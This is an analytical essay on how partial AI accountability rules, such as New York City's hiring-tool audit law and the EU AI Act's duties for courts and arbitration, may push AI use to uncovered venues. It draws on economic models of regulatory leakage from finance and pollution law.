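# Venue shifting when AI accountability rules cover only some channels

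## What it means for AI use to move to another venue

Laws that hold people accountable for using artificial intelligence rarely cover every use. A duty may bind a court but not a mediator, a company that sells a system but not one that keeps it for its own staff, or a domestic supplier but not a foreign one. A venue, or channel, is the setting in which someone uses an AI system or in which people resolve a dispute about it. A rule's scope trigger is the fact that makes the rule apply, such as putting a system on sale or letting it replace a human decision. Venue shifting means moving an activity from a venue that a rule covers to one that it does not, because of the rule. Scholars have studied such moves for decades in banking, tax and securities law. Direct evidence for AI is thin, partly because the rules are so new. The European Union's duties for high-risk systems, among the strictest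 in its AI Act, apply only from December 2027.

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), for example, regulates hiring tools that score, classify or recommend people and so "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgement. According to guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer must make sure that an independent auditor has tested such a tool for bias before using it to fill a job at a city office. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

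Suppose a firm with a New York office ranks applicants with software from an outside vendor. Besides complying, it can stop using the software, give the score a smaller role, build its own tool, buy one from a foreign vendor, or ignore the law and hope not to be caught. Most of these five alternatives are not venue shifting, even though they all look like ways around the rule.

An employer that stops using AI has exited, not moved its AI use to another venue. Michael Schulman, an employment attorney, told Columbia News Service that some employers had given up AI processes they were already using (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). Some of his clients worried that they would now reach a less diverse pool of candidates. That may be a bad result, but it is still exit because the AI use ended. A survey for *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers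 responded to the law, found a less clear case in which a company kept its tools for other jobs but chose not to use them for New York ones. This is also exit, unless the company then did more AI screening elsewhere to make up for it.

Giving the score a smaller role is reclassification, which means describing or redesigning an activity so that it falls outside a rule without moving it to another venue. The city's definition makes this possible. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), a score triggers the law in only three situations: the employer relies on nothing else, weights the score above every other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore applies to a firm that gives the score 40 percent of the weight, an interview 35 percent and a work sample 25 percent.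 If the firm swaps the weights of the score and the interview, and nobody uses the score to overrule other conclusions, the law stops applying even though the same software still scores the same applicants.

Reclassification can be hard to distinguish from non-compliance. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that companies escape the law by claiming some human involvement in hiring, but under the rule's text, some human involvement is not enough. A firm whose recruiters glance at each file but follow the ranking is still covered by the law, whatever its website claims, and outsiders cannot see how much weight the ranking carries. A firm that ignores the law is also non-compliant, but its activity has not moved to another venue. The risk may look tolerable to such a firm. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports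 that the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective".

Employers can't avoid this law by building a tool in-house or buying one abroad, though these moves sound most like a change of venue. The duty falls on the employer that uses the tool and depends on where the job is, regardless of where the vendor is. Other laws use other triggers. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops and supplies a system, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a firm is also a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, which includes supplying it for the firm's "own use in the Union". That seems to cover in-house tools, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which concerns the leading AI developers, still calls the Act's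 coverage of internal deployment "an open question".

New York's law leaves room for a real change of venue because it protects only people who have applied for a specific position. The city's guidance confirms that the law does not cover an employer's use of a tool to scan a résumé bank or to decide whom to invite to apply. A firm that moved its scoring from applicants to the résumé bank because of the audit duty would have shifted venue in the full sense. The guidance does not show that any employer has done this.

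### Lawful avoidance and ordinary growth

Regulatory arbitrage is the broader term for lawfully arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its substance stays the same. This can mean moving the activity or reclassifying it. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, explains why the temptation lasts. Suppose a bank must hold capital that costs it $1 for every $100 share it owns, but only 50 cents if it holds a derivative with the same payoff. Trading normally wears away price differences between equivalent goods, but it cannot remove this 50-cent gap, which lasts as long as the rule that creates it.

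*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the fullest catalogue of such manoeuvres for AI. It sorts ways of minimising the AI Act's burden by whether they target the Act's scope, its exemptions, or its categories of system and operator. A firm might place a human "veneer" over a system's output and argue that the system no longer acts with any autonomy, or it might send the output to staff outside the EU, who then make the decision that affects people inside it. To be included, a manoeuvre must be lawful, contrary to the Act's intent and economically rational, but nobody needs to have tried it. Yew and colleagues write that there is so far little documentation of such conduct in response to the Act, so they rely on precedents from elsewhere. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for instance, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic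 chemicals, which gave them similar crops outside the legal definition.

Activity outside a rule can also grow for reasons unrelated to it. Partnoy cites an estimate that heavier regulation of banks accounts for more than half of the recent growth in shadow banking, which is lending by firms without a bank's regulatory burdens. Attributing all of that growth to regulation would still greatly overstate its effect. The same error is easy to make with AI, because its use is growing quickly almost everywhere, whether or not a rule applies.

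### Where use and disputes can go

The four destinations that matter most for AI are arbitration, private settlement, internal use and offshore providers. What the public loses in a move to each one depends on what accountability consists of. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because it does not guarantee that anyone will scrutinise the information.

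Arbitration is a form of alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which means resolving disputes outside court. Another form is mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties agree but, unlike an arbitrator, cannot impose a binding decision. In arbitration, the parties question each other's evidence and receive a judgement with consequences, so much of what Bovens describes still applies between them. Everyone else loses the public record, since hearings are usually private and awards often go unpublished. They also lose precedent, because an award does not bind later tribunals.

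A private settlement also produces no judgement on who was right, and its terms are often confidential. How much stays hidden depends on who brought the claim. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination. The agency had alleged that the company's software rejected female candidates over 55 and male candidates over 60. That allegation is on record because a public agency sued. If an applicant had settled privately with the company instead, there might be no public record of the claim.

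Internal use means use of a system only within the organisation that built or configured it. Moving a system to internal use mainly removes outside testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the signals that a released product generates without its maker's help: user reports, researchers' analyses, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors. A system that stays inside the company generates none of these, so regulators learn only what the company chooses, or is obliged, to disclose. The paper is about the most advanced AI developers, which often run internal versions with fewer safeguards than the public ones. An employer's home-made hiring tool is a milder case because its effects do reach outsiders, although a rejected applicant sees only the rejection.

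An offshore provider is a supplier based outside the jurisdiction whose rule is at issue and hard for its authorities to reach. The law may still apply to such a provider, but authorities struggle to enforce it. The AI Act, for example, covers foreign providers when people use their systems' output in the Union, but collecting a fine from a company with no staff or assets there is difficult. Cities can face a similar problem. New York has power over employers within its limits but not over software vendors based elsewhere, which helps to explain why its audit duty falls on employers. *Null Compliance* points out that, as a result, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data.

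Arbitration can receive both disputes about harm done by AI and disputes that are decided with the help of AI. A rejected applicant who claims that hiring software discriminated by age has a dispute about harm done by AI, even if the arbitrator uses none. A worker's claim for unpaid wages is not about AI, but the arbitrator may use AI to weigh the evidence or draft the award. Rules on how judges may use AI could push the wage case out of court, but they give nobody a reason to move the discrimination case unless AI would help to decide that one too. Evidence that one kind of dispute is moving is therefore not evidence that the other is. To detect a shift in AI-assisted decisions, a researcher would have to know which tools arbitrators use. Detecting a shift in disputes about AI harm would require knowing which claims people file and where.

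### When a lighter venue is a haven

An accountability haven is a venue that attracts an activity because fewer people there can learn of it, question it or obtain a remedy. A move made for other reasons does not make a venue a haven. Companies and claimants also choose arbitration for its speed or cost, a settlement can spare a claimant a public fight, and a hospital may build its own system to keep patient records in the building. These venues may have few AI rules and still have their own checks, such as an arbitrator's power to order compensation or an internal audit team that can halt a project.

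The covered venue may also provide less accountability than its name implies. New York's law requires employers to publish audit results but does not require them to act on bad ones. By Bovens's standard, that is mostly the informing stage of accountability. Ordinary discrimination law applies whether or not the audit law does, so a firm that avoids the audit duty escapes some scrutiny, but much less than a firm that puts its conduct beyond the reach of any court.

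Firms also don't exploit every regulatory gap they find. In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), law professor Elizabeth Pollman asks why there isn't more regulatory arbitrage. One answer is public reaction. Uber's treatment of its drivers as non-employees, together with a run of scandals, led to more oversight and restrictions on its licence to operate. Another is that a place's laws come together with other things a firm needs. California kept its technology companies despite high taxes because it also offered talent and favourable employment law. Firms move more readily when they can choose a single law separately. Facebook, for example, changed its terms of service so that its US headquarters, under less strict privacy law, took over the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office, and it didn't have to relocate. Much AI use is probably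 closer to the Facebook case, since a firm can often reroute software without moving its people, but this is a guess about how easily firms can move, not a finding about what they do.

### What would prove a shift

To show that a rule moved an activity to another venue, a researcher needs evidence that the activity fell where the rule applies and rose by a matching amount where it doesn't. The timing of these changes must fit the rule, and the researcher also needs a comparison group that the rule did not affect. If the activity fell without rising elsewhere, people may have stopped doing it, and a rise elsewhere without that fall may be new activity.

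The choice of comparison group can greatly change an estimate of how much AI use has moved. In an invented example, 100 firms in one city screen applicants with software and 40 use it to search résumé banks. The city starts to require audits for screening only. A year later 70 firms screen and 65 search, so it looks as if 25 of the 30 lost uses have moved. But in a similar city with no such rule, screening stayed at 100 while searching rose from 40 to 55 because the search tools improved. Only 10 of the 25 added search uses can then be attributed to the rule, and even that assumes the two cities would have changed in the same way without it. The leakage rate, the usual measure of displacement, compares such a rise with the fall in the use the rule covers. Researchers call this a natural experiment, because a rule changes for some people or places and not for others without anyone running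 a trial.

A study's comparison group must not be the place where the AI use moves. If New York firms responded to the law by screening more applicants with AI for jobs in New Jersey, a study that used New Jersey as its unaffected comparison group would count the same move twice, as a fall in New York and a rise in New Jersey.

Timing also makes these moves hard to identify. New York enacted its law in 2021, put it into effect in January 2023 and began enforcement that July. A firm could have rearranged its hiring well before enforcement began, and a study that starts in July 2023 would miss that change. With arbitration, researchers could instead mistake an existing practice for a move. Many companies wrote arbitration clauses into their contracts long before anyone drafted an AI rule, so an AI dispute that goes to arbitration today may be there because of an older clause.

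The New York evidence can't show that AI use moved to another venue, because there is no reliable count of how many employers used the software beforehand. Without one, nobody can measure a fall in use, let alone match it to a rise elsewhere. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the public pages of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 may include firms that use no such tool, have never heard of the law, are still looking for an auditor, have decided that the law does not cover them, or are withholding an unfavourable audit. Of the 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some of those may have reclassified their tools, and others may never have had one.

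Measuring the rise is even harder when activity at the destination is hidden. A researcher can count new lawsuits in another court, but confidential settlements and internal systems leave far less to count. Failing to find growth there is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. It doesn't show that the activity moved there either, because the activity may have stopped or never existed.

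## What economic theory predicts when a rule covers only part of an activity

In economic terms, changing venue has a price, and people pay it when they get more in return. An AI user that moves out of a rule's reach saves the cost of complying. In exchange it pays to switch, loses some value because the new venue serves it less well, and runs some risk of penalties there. It should move when

compliance cost saved > switching cost + value lost + expected penalties.

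An employer that would spend $200,000 complying with an audit rule could instead rebuild its hiring process outside the rule for $90,000 (all figures here are invented). The new process would pick slightly worse candidates, which would cost the employer $60,000. Its lawyers estimate a 2 percent chance that a court would treat the move as a breach and impose $1 million in penalties, an expected cost of $20,000. Moving would cost $170,000 in total, so the employer moves. If the worse candidates cost it $100,000 instead, the total would be $210,000, and it would comply.

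The employer can also stop using the tool, or stay where it is and break the rule. It will stop if the tool is worth only $150,000, since complying and moving both cost more. Breaking the rule makes sense when enforcement is weak. If ignoring the audit duty carries an expected penalty of $30,000, the employer has no reason to spend $170,000 to escape it. A rule that nobody enforces should therefore cause very little venue shifting. New York's hiring law, whose enforcement the State Comptroller found ineffective, may be an example.

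### What each cost looks like for AI

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. Openly breaking the Act can cost far more, since its heaviest fines reach up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. Firms therefore have a reason to avoid the Act's duties and a strong reason to do so lawfully.

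The saving from switching has also been delayed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* (2026), a regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Waiting may be the cheapest response, because a firm that pays to switch now saves nothing until the duties apply and will have wasted its money if legislators soften them first.

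How much a party loses by avoiding a rule depends on where it moves the activity. A developer that withdraws a product from sale and keeps it for its own staff escapes any duty tied to sale but gives up the revenue, so only a firm that wanted the tool mainly for itself loses little. Two companies that take a dispute to mediation instead of court lose the certainty of a binding decision, which matters a great deal unless they expect to agree.

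Switching costs and expected penalties both depend on how easily an activity crosses a border. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, contrast physical goods with digital ones. A government can seize cars at a port, so a car maker gains little by moving production abroad to escape a rule on the cars themselves. A company can copy software at almost no cost and supply it over the internet, which is much harder for authorities to stop.

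### From one user's choice to total harm

The leakage rate adds up these individual choices:

leakage rate = rise in uses outside the rule ÷ fall in uses inside it.

Suppose a rule covers 1,000 uses of AI. After it takes effect, 120 of them move outside the rule and 80 stop. The leakage rate is 120 ÷ 200, or 60 percent. Whether the rule still reduces harm depends on how harmful a use is inside and outside it. Say each use causes 10 units of harm before the rule, 6 under it and 12 outside it.

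| | Uses | Harm per use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| After: still covered | 800 | 6 | 4,800 |
| After: moved elsewhere | 120 | 12 | 1,440 |
| After: stopped | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| After: all uses | | | 6,240 |

Total harm falls by more than a third, even though most of the uses that left went somewhere worse.

The rule can backfire if enough users move. Assume that everyone who leaves reappears elsewhere, and call the share that leaves *m*. Total harm is then 1,000 × [6(1 − *m*) + 12*m*], which simplifies to 6,000 + 6,000*m*. It exceeds the original 10,000 only when *m* is greater than 4,000 ÷ 6,000, so more than two thirds of users have to move. In general, the threshold is

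(harm before − harm under the rule) ÷ (harm outside − harm under the rule).

If a use outside the rule is no more harmful than it was before the rule, the threshold is at least 100 percent and the rule can't backfire in this way. If harm outside is 24 instead of 12, the threshold drops to 22 percent. A weak rule also backfires more easily. With harm outside at 12, a rule that lowers harm per use only from 10 to 9 backfires once more than a third of users move, although a weak rule is probably easier to obey and so drives fewer of them away.

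A rule can succeed despite a high leakage rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 uses leave and all 10 reappear elsewhere, leakage is 100 percent, but total harm is 6,060, lower than in the table. Researchers therefore need to know how many uses left, and which ones, as well as the leakage rate. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) points out that when duties grow with the assessed risk of a system, so does the incentive to shift its functions across organisational or national borders. If the riskiest uses leave first, the rule will look more successful than it is when judged by the uses that stay.

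The table also covers only harm, so the 80 uses that stopped appear as a pure gain, even though some of them may have been useful.

### The boundary problem in finance

Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argues that any financial rule with real effect lowers returns for firms inside its boundary and puts them at a disadvantage to firms just outside, so business moves to close substitutes beyond the boundary. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a 2009 report that Goodhart co-wrote, adds that regulated banks open affiliates outside the boundary to capture this business, as commercial banks did before the 2007 crisis with investment vehicles that they kept off their balance sheets.

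The report's clearest illustration is an old proposal for "narrow banks", in which the state would protect only banks that hold safe assets they can sell quickly, and let all the others fail. Safe assets earn little, so narrow banks would pay their depositors little, and in good times depositors would move their money to the unprotected banks. In a panic they would rush to move it back, and the boundary between protected and unprotected banks would make the crisis worse by forcing the unprotected ones to sell assets at fire-sale prices.

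Much of this applies to AI. A company could offer a compliant product through one subsidiary and run a similar system through another that the rule doesn't cover. The panic has no obvious counterpart, since users who abandon an unapproved chatbot don't force its owner to sell assets quickly at low prices. According to the report, some bank affiliates were legally separate but shared the parent's reputation, so the parent might feel unable to let them fail. The public may likewise blame an AI company for a risky system it moved to an affiliate.

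The report allows that partial rules can be useful. Its aim is to keep essential institutions from failing, and moving risky lending elsewhere can serve that aim. British regulators, for example, were relieved that foreign banks rather than British ones had financed Canary Wharf, a large London office project. Whether a shift to another venue defeats an AI rule likewise depends on the rule's purpose. A rule meant to protect the reliability of court judgments can succeed even if it leads mediators to use more AI, but one meant to protect job applicants from a biased score fails if the same people get the same score in another venue.

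According to the report, a regulator should draw the boundary between activities that few people would substitute for each other, and a rule that nobody tries to avoid may be ineffective. A lack of visible venue shifting in AI could therefore mean that moving is too expensive or that the rules don't yet constrain anyone.

### What pollution models add

*Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2007) models an industry with a few large producers, only some of which must pay for their emissions. Paying raises those firms' costs, so they produce less. The market price then rises, and the exempt firms produce more.

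A two-firm version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Each firm spends $10 to make a unit, and the market price is $100 minus the total number of units sold. Without regulation, each firm makes 30 units. A regulator then charges one of them $15 a unit for its emissions. That firm cuts its output to 20, and the other raises its output to 35. The exempt firm has replaced 5 of the 10 lost units, so leakage is 50 percent. If both firms emit the same amount per unit, total emissions fall. If the exempt firm emits twice as much per unit, total emissions don't change, and if it emits more than twice as much, they rise.

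Leakage grows with competition. If there are ten such firms and the regulator charges only one, the other nine replace 90 percent of the output that firm cuts. By the same logic, a rule that covers only a few AI vendors should leak more when many vendors are interchangeable than when only a handful can build the system in question.

Fowlie also simulated a cap on greenhouse gases from California's electricity supply. Emissions fell by about 3 percent when out-of-state producers were exempt, compared with 9 to 10 percent when the cap covered all producers. Increases at exempt plants cancelled 62 to 65 percent of the cuts at regulated ones, and each ton saved cost almost three times as much as under the full cap. In the later journal version, Fowlie (2009), it cost more than twice as much. These results come from a model, and economists have studied what power companies actually did separately.

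Partial coverage isn't always worse than full coverage. Where large producers hold back output to keep prices high, inefficient firms can end up with too much of the market. A charge on only the inefficient firms shifts production to lower-cost rivals, and Fowlie shows that this gain can make the partial rule better overall. Similarly, an AI use that moves out of a rule's reach adds harm only if it does more harm at its destination than it would under the rule. In the earlier AI example, if all 200 departing uses went to a venue where each caused 4 units of harm instead of 12, total harm would be 5,600, less than the 6,000 if everyone stayed and complied.

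Fowlie could assume that pollution does the same damage wherever it occurs. When an AI use moves to a channel the rule doesn't cover, the damage may depend on whether anyone in the new channel can notice a mistake and get it corrected. The number of uses that moved is therefore a worse measure of harm than tons of carbon are.

### A rule can backfire even if nobody moves

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines a different kind of gap. In the model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for both of them or only one.

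Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each unit of safety brings in $2, which the two companies split equally, and that each company's cost is half the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds one unit and the product reaches a safety level of 2. The regulator now requires only the specialist to deliver at least 1.6. The general developer can choose to add none, because the specialist must reach 1.6 anyway and still makes a small profit. The developer's profit rises from $1.50 to $1.60, the specialist's falls from $1.50 to $0.32, and the product's safety level falls from 2 to 1.6.

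In one of the paper's simulations, a safety minimum for specialists alone made the product less safe in two of three fields. Setting a minimum for the general developer as well prevented this. The result holds only for weak rules, and the paper doesn't test it on real companies. But it means a fall in safety after a partial rule is not, by itself, evidence of venue shifting.

### How governments and firms compete over AI rules

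Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a game played in rounds. A government first regulates conduct inside its borders, where enforcement is cheapest. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity to a laxer country while still serving customers in the first one. If they move the activity, the government can tolerate it or extend its law to conduct abroad.

Lancieri and colleagues give Google Books as one example of a successful move. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law offered a fair-use defence, and then made the service available in Europe. But governments can respond to a move. After a US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires US companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it. Lancieri and colleagues argue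 that moving abroad to avoid a rule is "relatively rare", even for digital products, partly because companies anticipate such responses.

The AI Act's reach over foreign providers makes such moves harder, but Lancieri and colleagues see a gap that resembles the Google Books case. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU, so developers have a reason to train their models there.

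When countries compete for companies, a country that attracts them with light rules gains jobs and exports, while people elsewhere bear some of the harm. Lancieri and colleagues argue that this happened with technology companies in Ireland. Countries could prevent it by agreeing on common rules, but the researchers doubt that they will for AI, because governments disagree about the dangers and many regard leadership in AI as a matter of national security. The researchers suggest that a broad agreement would require something like a consensus that AI threatens humanity.

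Lancieri and colleagues doubt for similar reasons that the EU can set the world's AI rules alone. Other governments have too much at stake to let a foreign regulator decide how the technology develops, and companies can push back by lobbying or by withholding products, as Apple and Meta did with some AI models in Europe. They expect a patchwork of national rules, with some cooperation among allies because building separate large models for each market is expensive.

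Some later events fit this account. In a ProMarket summary, Lancieri and colleagues suggest that President Trump's January 2025 order rescinding several AI safety measures may invite companies to shift operations to the United States, though the order isn't evidence that any company has done so. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties followed pressure from large technology companies, but World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* cautions that public sources don't show how much of the delay was due to outside pressure and how much to real difficulties in implementing the law.

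### Why firms might follow the strict rule everywhere

A partial rule can also spread beyond its territory. California has often had stricter consumer and environmental rules than other US states, and its market is too large for most manufacturers to give up. Making one product for the whole country can be cheaper than making two, so some companies apply California's standard everywhere. Scholars call this the California effect. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) makes the same argument about the EU and the world.

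The California effect, in which a strict rule spreads beyond the market that adopts it, depends on a large market, strict rules and savings from uniform production. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) adds three conditions. The regulator needs the expertise and powers to enforce its rules, and whatever it regulates must be unable to leave. A rule on consumer products therefore spreads more easily than a tax on financial trades, because European consumers stay in Europe while capital can go elsewhere. The company must also find it impractical, for legal, technical or economic reasons, to keep separate standards for separate markets.

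A company might fail any of these conditions. EU rules on recycling old cars changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers made, but had little effect on US car makers, which sold almost no cars in Europe. When the EU required USB-C, Apple could have kept its own charging port on iPhones sold elsewhere, but it switched worldwide.

An AI company will follow the EU's rules everywhere if that costs less than maintaining a separate version for other countries. If following the rules everywhere would cost €500,000 a year in lost features and extra work, and a separate version would cost €700,000, the company will sell the EU version everywhere. If a separate version needs only a changed setting and costs €20,000, it will sell both versions.

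Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this reasoning to the draft AI Act. Separate versions are expensive when they require "early forking", which means changing something fundamental at the start of development and then maintaining two systems. They thought the Brussels effect was particularly likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal technology, and less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets tend to be regional. Nobody can check most of this forecast yet because the high-risk duties don't yet apply.

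The disagreement with Lancieri and colleagues is mainly about politics. Both papers accept that scale pushes AI companies towards a single product, but Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to interfere. The Brussels effect also explains little about moves within one country. Even if a vendor sells an EU-compliant product worldwide, a customer can still build its own tool, and two companies can still take their dispute to arbitration. A similar effect could occur inside an organisation, though. A law firm might apply a court's AI disclosure rule to all its work, including arbitrations, because one office policy is easier to run than two.

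### The missing number

Whether activity moves out of a partial rule's reach or the rule's effects spread beyond it depends heavily on the cost of switching, which can't be derived from theory alone. *AI regulation* suggests that digital services can move at little cost, but the R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports that businesses building on large AI models "all lament high switching costs", though it gives no figure. Both could be right, since a developer may find it easy to train a model in another country while its customers struggle to replace that model in their software.

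For older industries, economists can estimate more from the data they have. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* offers simple formulas that use ordinary facts about an industry, though its illustrative estimate for European steel still covers a wide range, from 25 to 30 percent leakage to much higher.

For AI, the compliance estimates give only an upper limit on what an owner would pay to move. If following the AI Act adds at most 17 percent to the cost of a €1 million system, moving saves its owner at most €170,000. How many owners move also depends on how switching costs vary among them. Suppose each owner would save the full €170,000, the average switching cost is €200,000, and moving has no other costs. Nobody moves if every owner faces the average, but half move if half face €50,000 and the rest face €350,000.

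## What the rules say about AI in courts and in arbitration

Two companies with a contract dispute can go to court or, if both agree, to an arbitrator. If judges had to follow strict rules on AI and arbitrators did not, companies that wanted a fast AI-assisted decision would have a reason to arbitrate. So far the written rules give them little reason. In the EU the same duties for high-risk AI will apply to judges and arbitrators, and in the United States the main proposal for a federal court rule on AI evidence has stalled. Courts and arbitration differ more in how easily anyone can find out that a decision-maker has misused AI than in their written rules.

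### What the EU's high-risk duties cover

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts. It also covers systems "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, narrows to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties.

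On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk AI, which the arbitration specialist Maxi Scherer discusses in *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). The Commission's examples of alternative dispute resolution include arbitration, mediation, ombudsmen and complaints boards, and national law determines whether an outcome has legal effects. An arbitral award usually has legal effects because courts will enforce it, often abroad under a treaty called the New York Convention. The outcome of mediation usually doesn't, because it isn't binding by itself.

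The draft interprets point 8(a) broadly. A system is high-risk if it either interprets the facts and the law or applies one to the other, and it doesn't have to do both. Nor does it have to decide anything, as long as it assists the person who does. The examples in the draft are about judges, but the Commission indicates that they can also guide ADR, which would give roughly this result:

| Use of AI | Court | Arbitration | Mediation |
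|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the decision | High-risk | High-risk | Usually not |
| Choosing precedents and suggesting how they apply | High-risk | High-risk | Usually not |
| Analysis by an expert whom the judge or tribunal appointed | May be high-risk | May be high-risk | Usually not |
| Analysis by an expert whom one party hired | No | No | No |
| Helping a party's lawyer write submissions | No | No | No |
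| Transcribing a hearing | No | No | No |
| Searching the evidence and building a chronology | No | No | No |

Article 6(3) of the Act also exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a human has already finished. A proofreading tool qualifies, as does a tool that checks whether a judge who has drafted a decision overlooked anything in the file. Many tools fall between these and a system that drafts legal reasoning. For example, a tool that summarizes 5,000 pages of evidence doesn't decide the case, but an arbitrator who reads only the summary may miss whatever it leaves out.

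A supplier can't take a drafting system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. Barry Appleton, a law professor who commented on the draft, points out in Wolters Kluwer's *AI in Arbitration* (2026) that human involvement doesn't change a system's intended purpose under the guidelines. This makes the AI Act harder to avoid by reclassification than New York's hiring law, which stops applying if an employer gives the software's score a little less weight.

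Once the duties apply, the supplier of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, test its data, document how it works and register it. An arbitrator who uses the system is a deployer and will have to oversee it, monitor how it operates and keep its logs. People affected by the decision will be able to ask what part the system played. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of global turnover.

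### Gaps that remain

Mediation is the clearest way to avoid these duties. Suppose an AI system proposes a settlement figure, a mediator passes it on, and two companies sign a contract for that amount. The contract binds them but the mediator's proposal did not, so the system would probably stay outside the high-risk category. If an arbitrator used the same system to award the same sum, the system would be high-risk. But mediation only works for companies that can agree on the result.

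Lawyers' own tools are exempt because lawyers don't act on behalf of the judge or tribunal. The exemption applies equally in court and in arbitration, so it gives nobody a reason to change venue, but it could shift AI work from the tribunal to the lawyers within a case. A tribunal that found the duties burdensome could stop using AI to analyse the evidence and instead ask each side for an analysis, which the lawyers would prepare with AI. This is only a possibility, since the duties don't apply yet.

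General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. A system's category depends on the purpose its supplier states in instructions and advertising, so a research assistant marketed to arbitrators is more likely to be high-risk than a chatbot that can do the same work. An arbitrator who uses the chatbot to weigh evidence may turn it into a high-risk system and take on some of the supplier's duties. It is unclear how far this applies, whether the user is an arbitrator or a judge.

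### Which arbitrations, and from when

Parties can move an arbitration's legal home, or seat, to another country with a few words in their contract, which they can't do with a national court. The courts of the seat supervise the case, even if hearings take place elsewhere. The AI Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when people use a system's output in the Union, but Scherer notes that the draft guidelines don't explain what this means for arbitration.

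Three arbitrators who live in Singapore might use AI to draft an award in a New York-seated case between a Brazilian company and a German one. If the Brazilian company wins and enforces the award against a warehouse in Hamburg, the Act might apply because a party is German or because a German court enforces the award. It might also not apply, because neither the seat nor the arbitrators are in the EU.

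If the seat of arbitration determines whether the Act applies, companies can avoid it by naming London instead of Paris in their contract. That is easy to do, but it also changes which courts supervise the case. If the arbitrators' residence determines it, the parties can appoint people who live elsewhere. A test based on where the award is enforced would be the hardest to avoid, but arbitrators drafting an award often can't know where the winner will try to collect. They might have to follow the Act in every case to be safe, which would be a small Brussels effect.

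None of this applies yet, because most tools for judges and arbitrators are stand-alone systems, whose postponed duties start on 2 December 2027. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines, which Scherer gives as one reason for the postponement. Its consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and final guidelines were expected by the end of the year. They do not appear to have been adopted by early December, so exactly how far the rules cover arbitration could still change.

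### The stalled US rule on AI evidence

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. The rule applies when the expert relied on AI, but it doesn't clearly apply to AI output presented without an expert. For example, a police officer might run facial-recognition software without knowing how it works, then present the match in court. The party offering the match could face less scrutiny by not calling an expert, which resembles reclassification, although the case stays in the same court.

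The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by requiring a party that offers AI output without an expert to meet the same reliability standard that applies to a human expert's conclusions. The committee that drafted the rule released a first version for public comment in August 2025. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, describes the rule's progress.

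Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that some commenters thought the draft rule premature, and that the Justice Department argued Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the draft's term "machine-generated" too broad. Commenters disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert or could rely on other proof, such as independent tests showing a low error rate.

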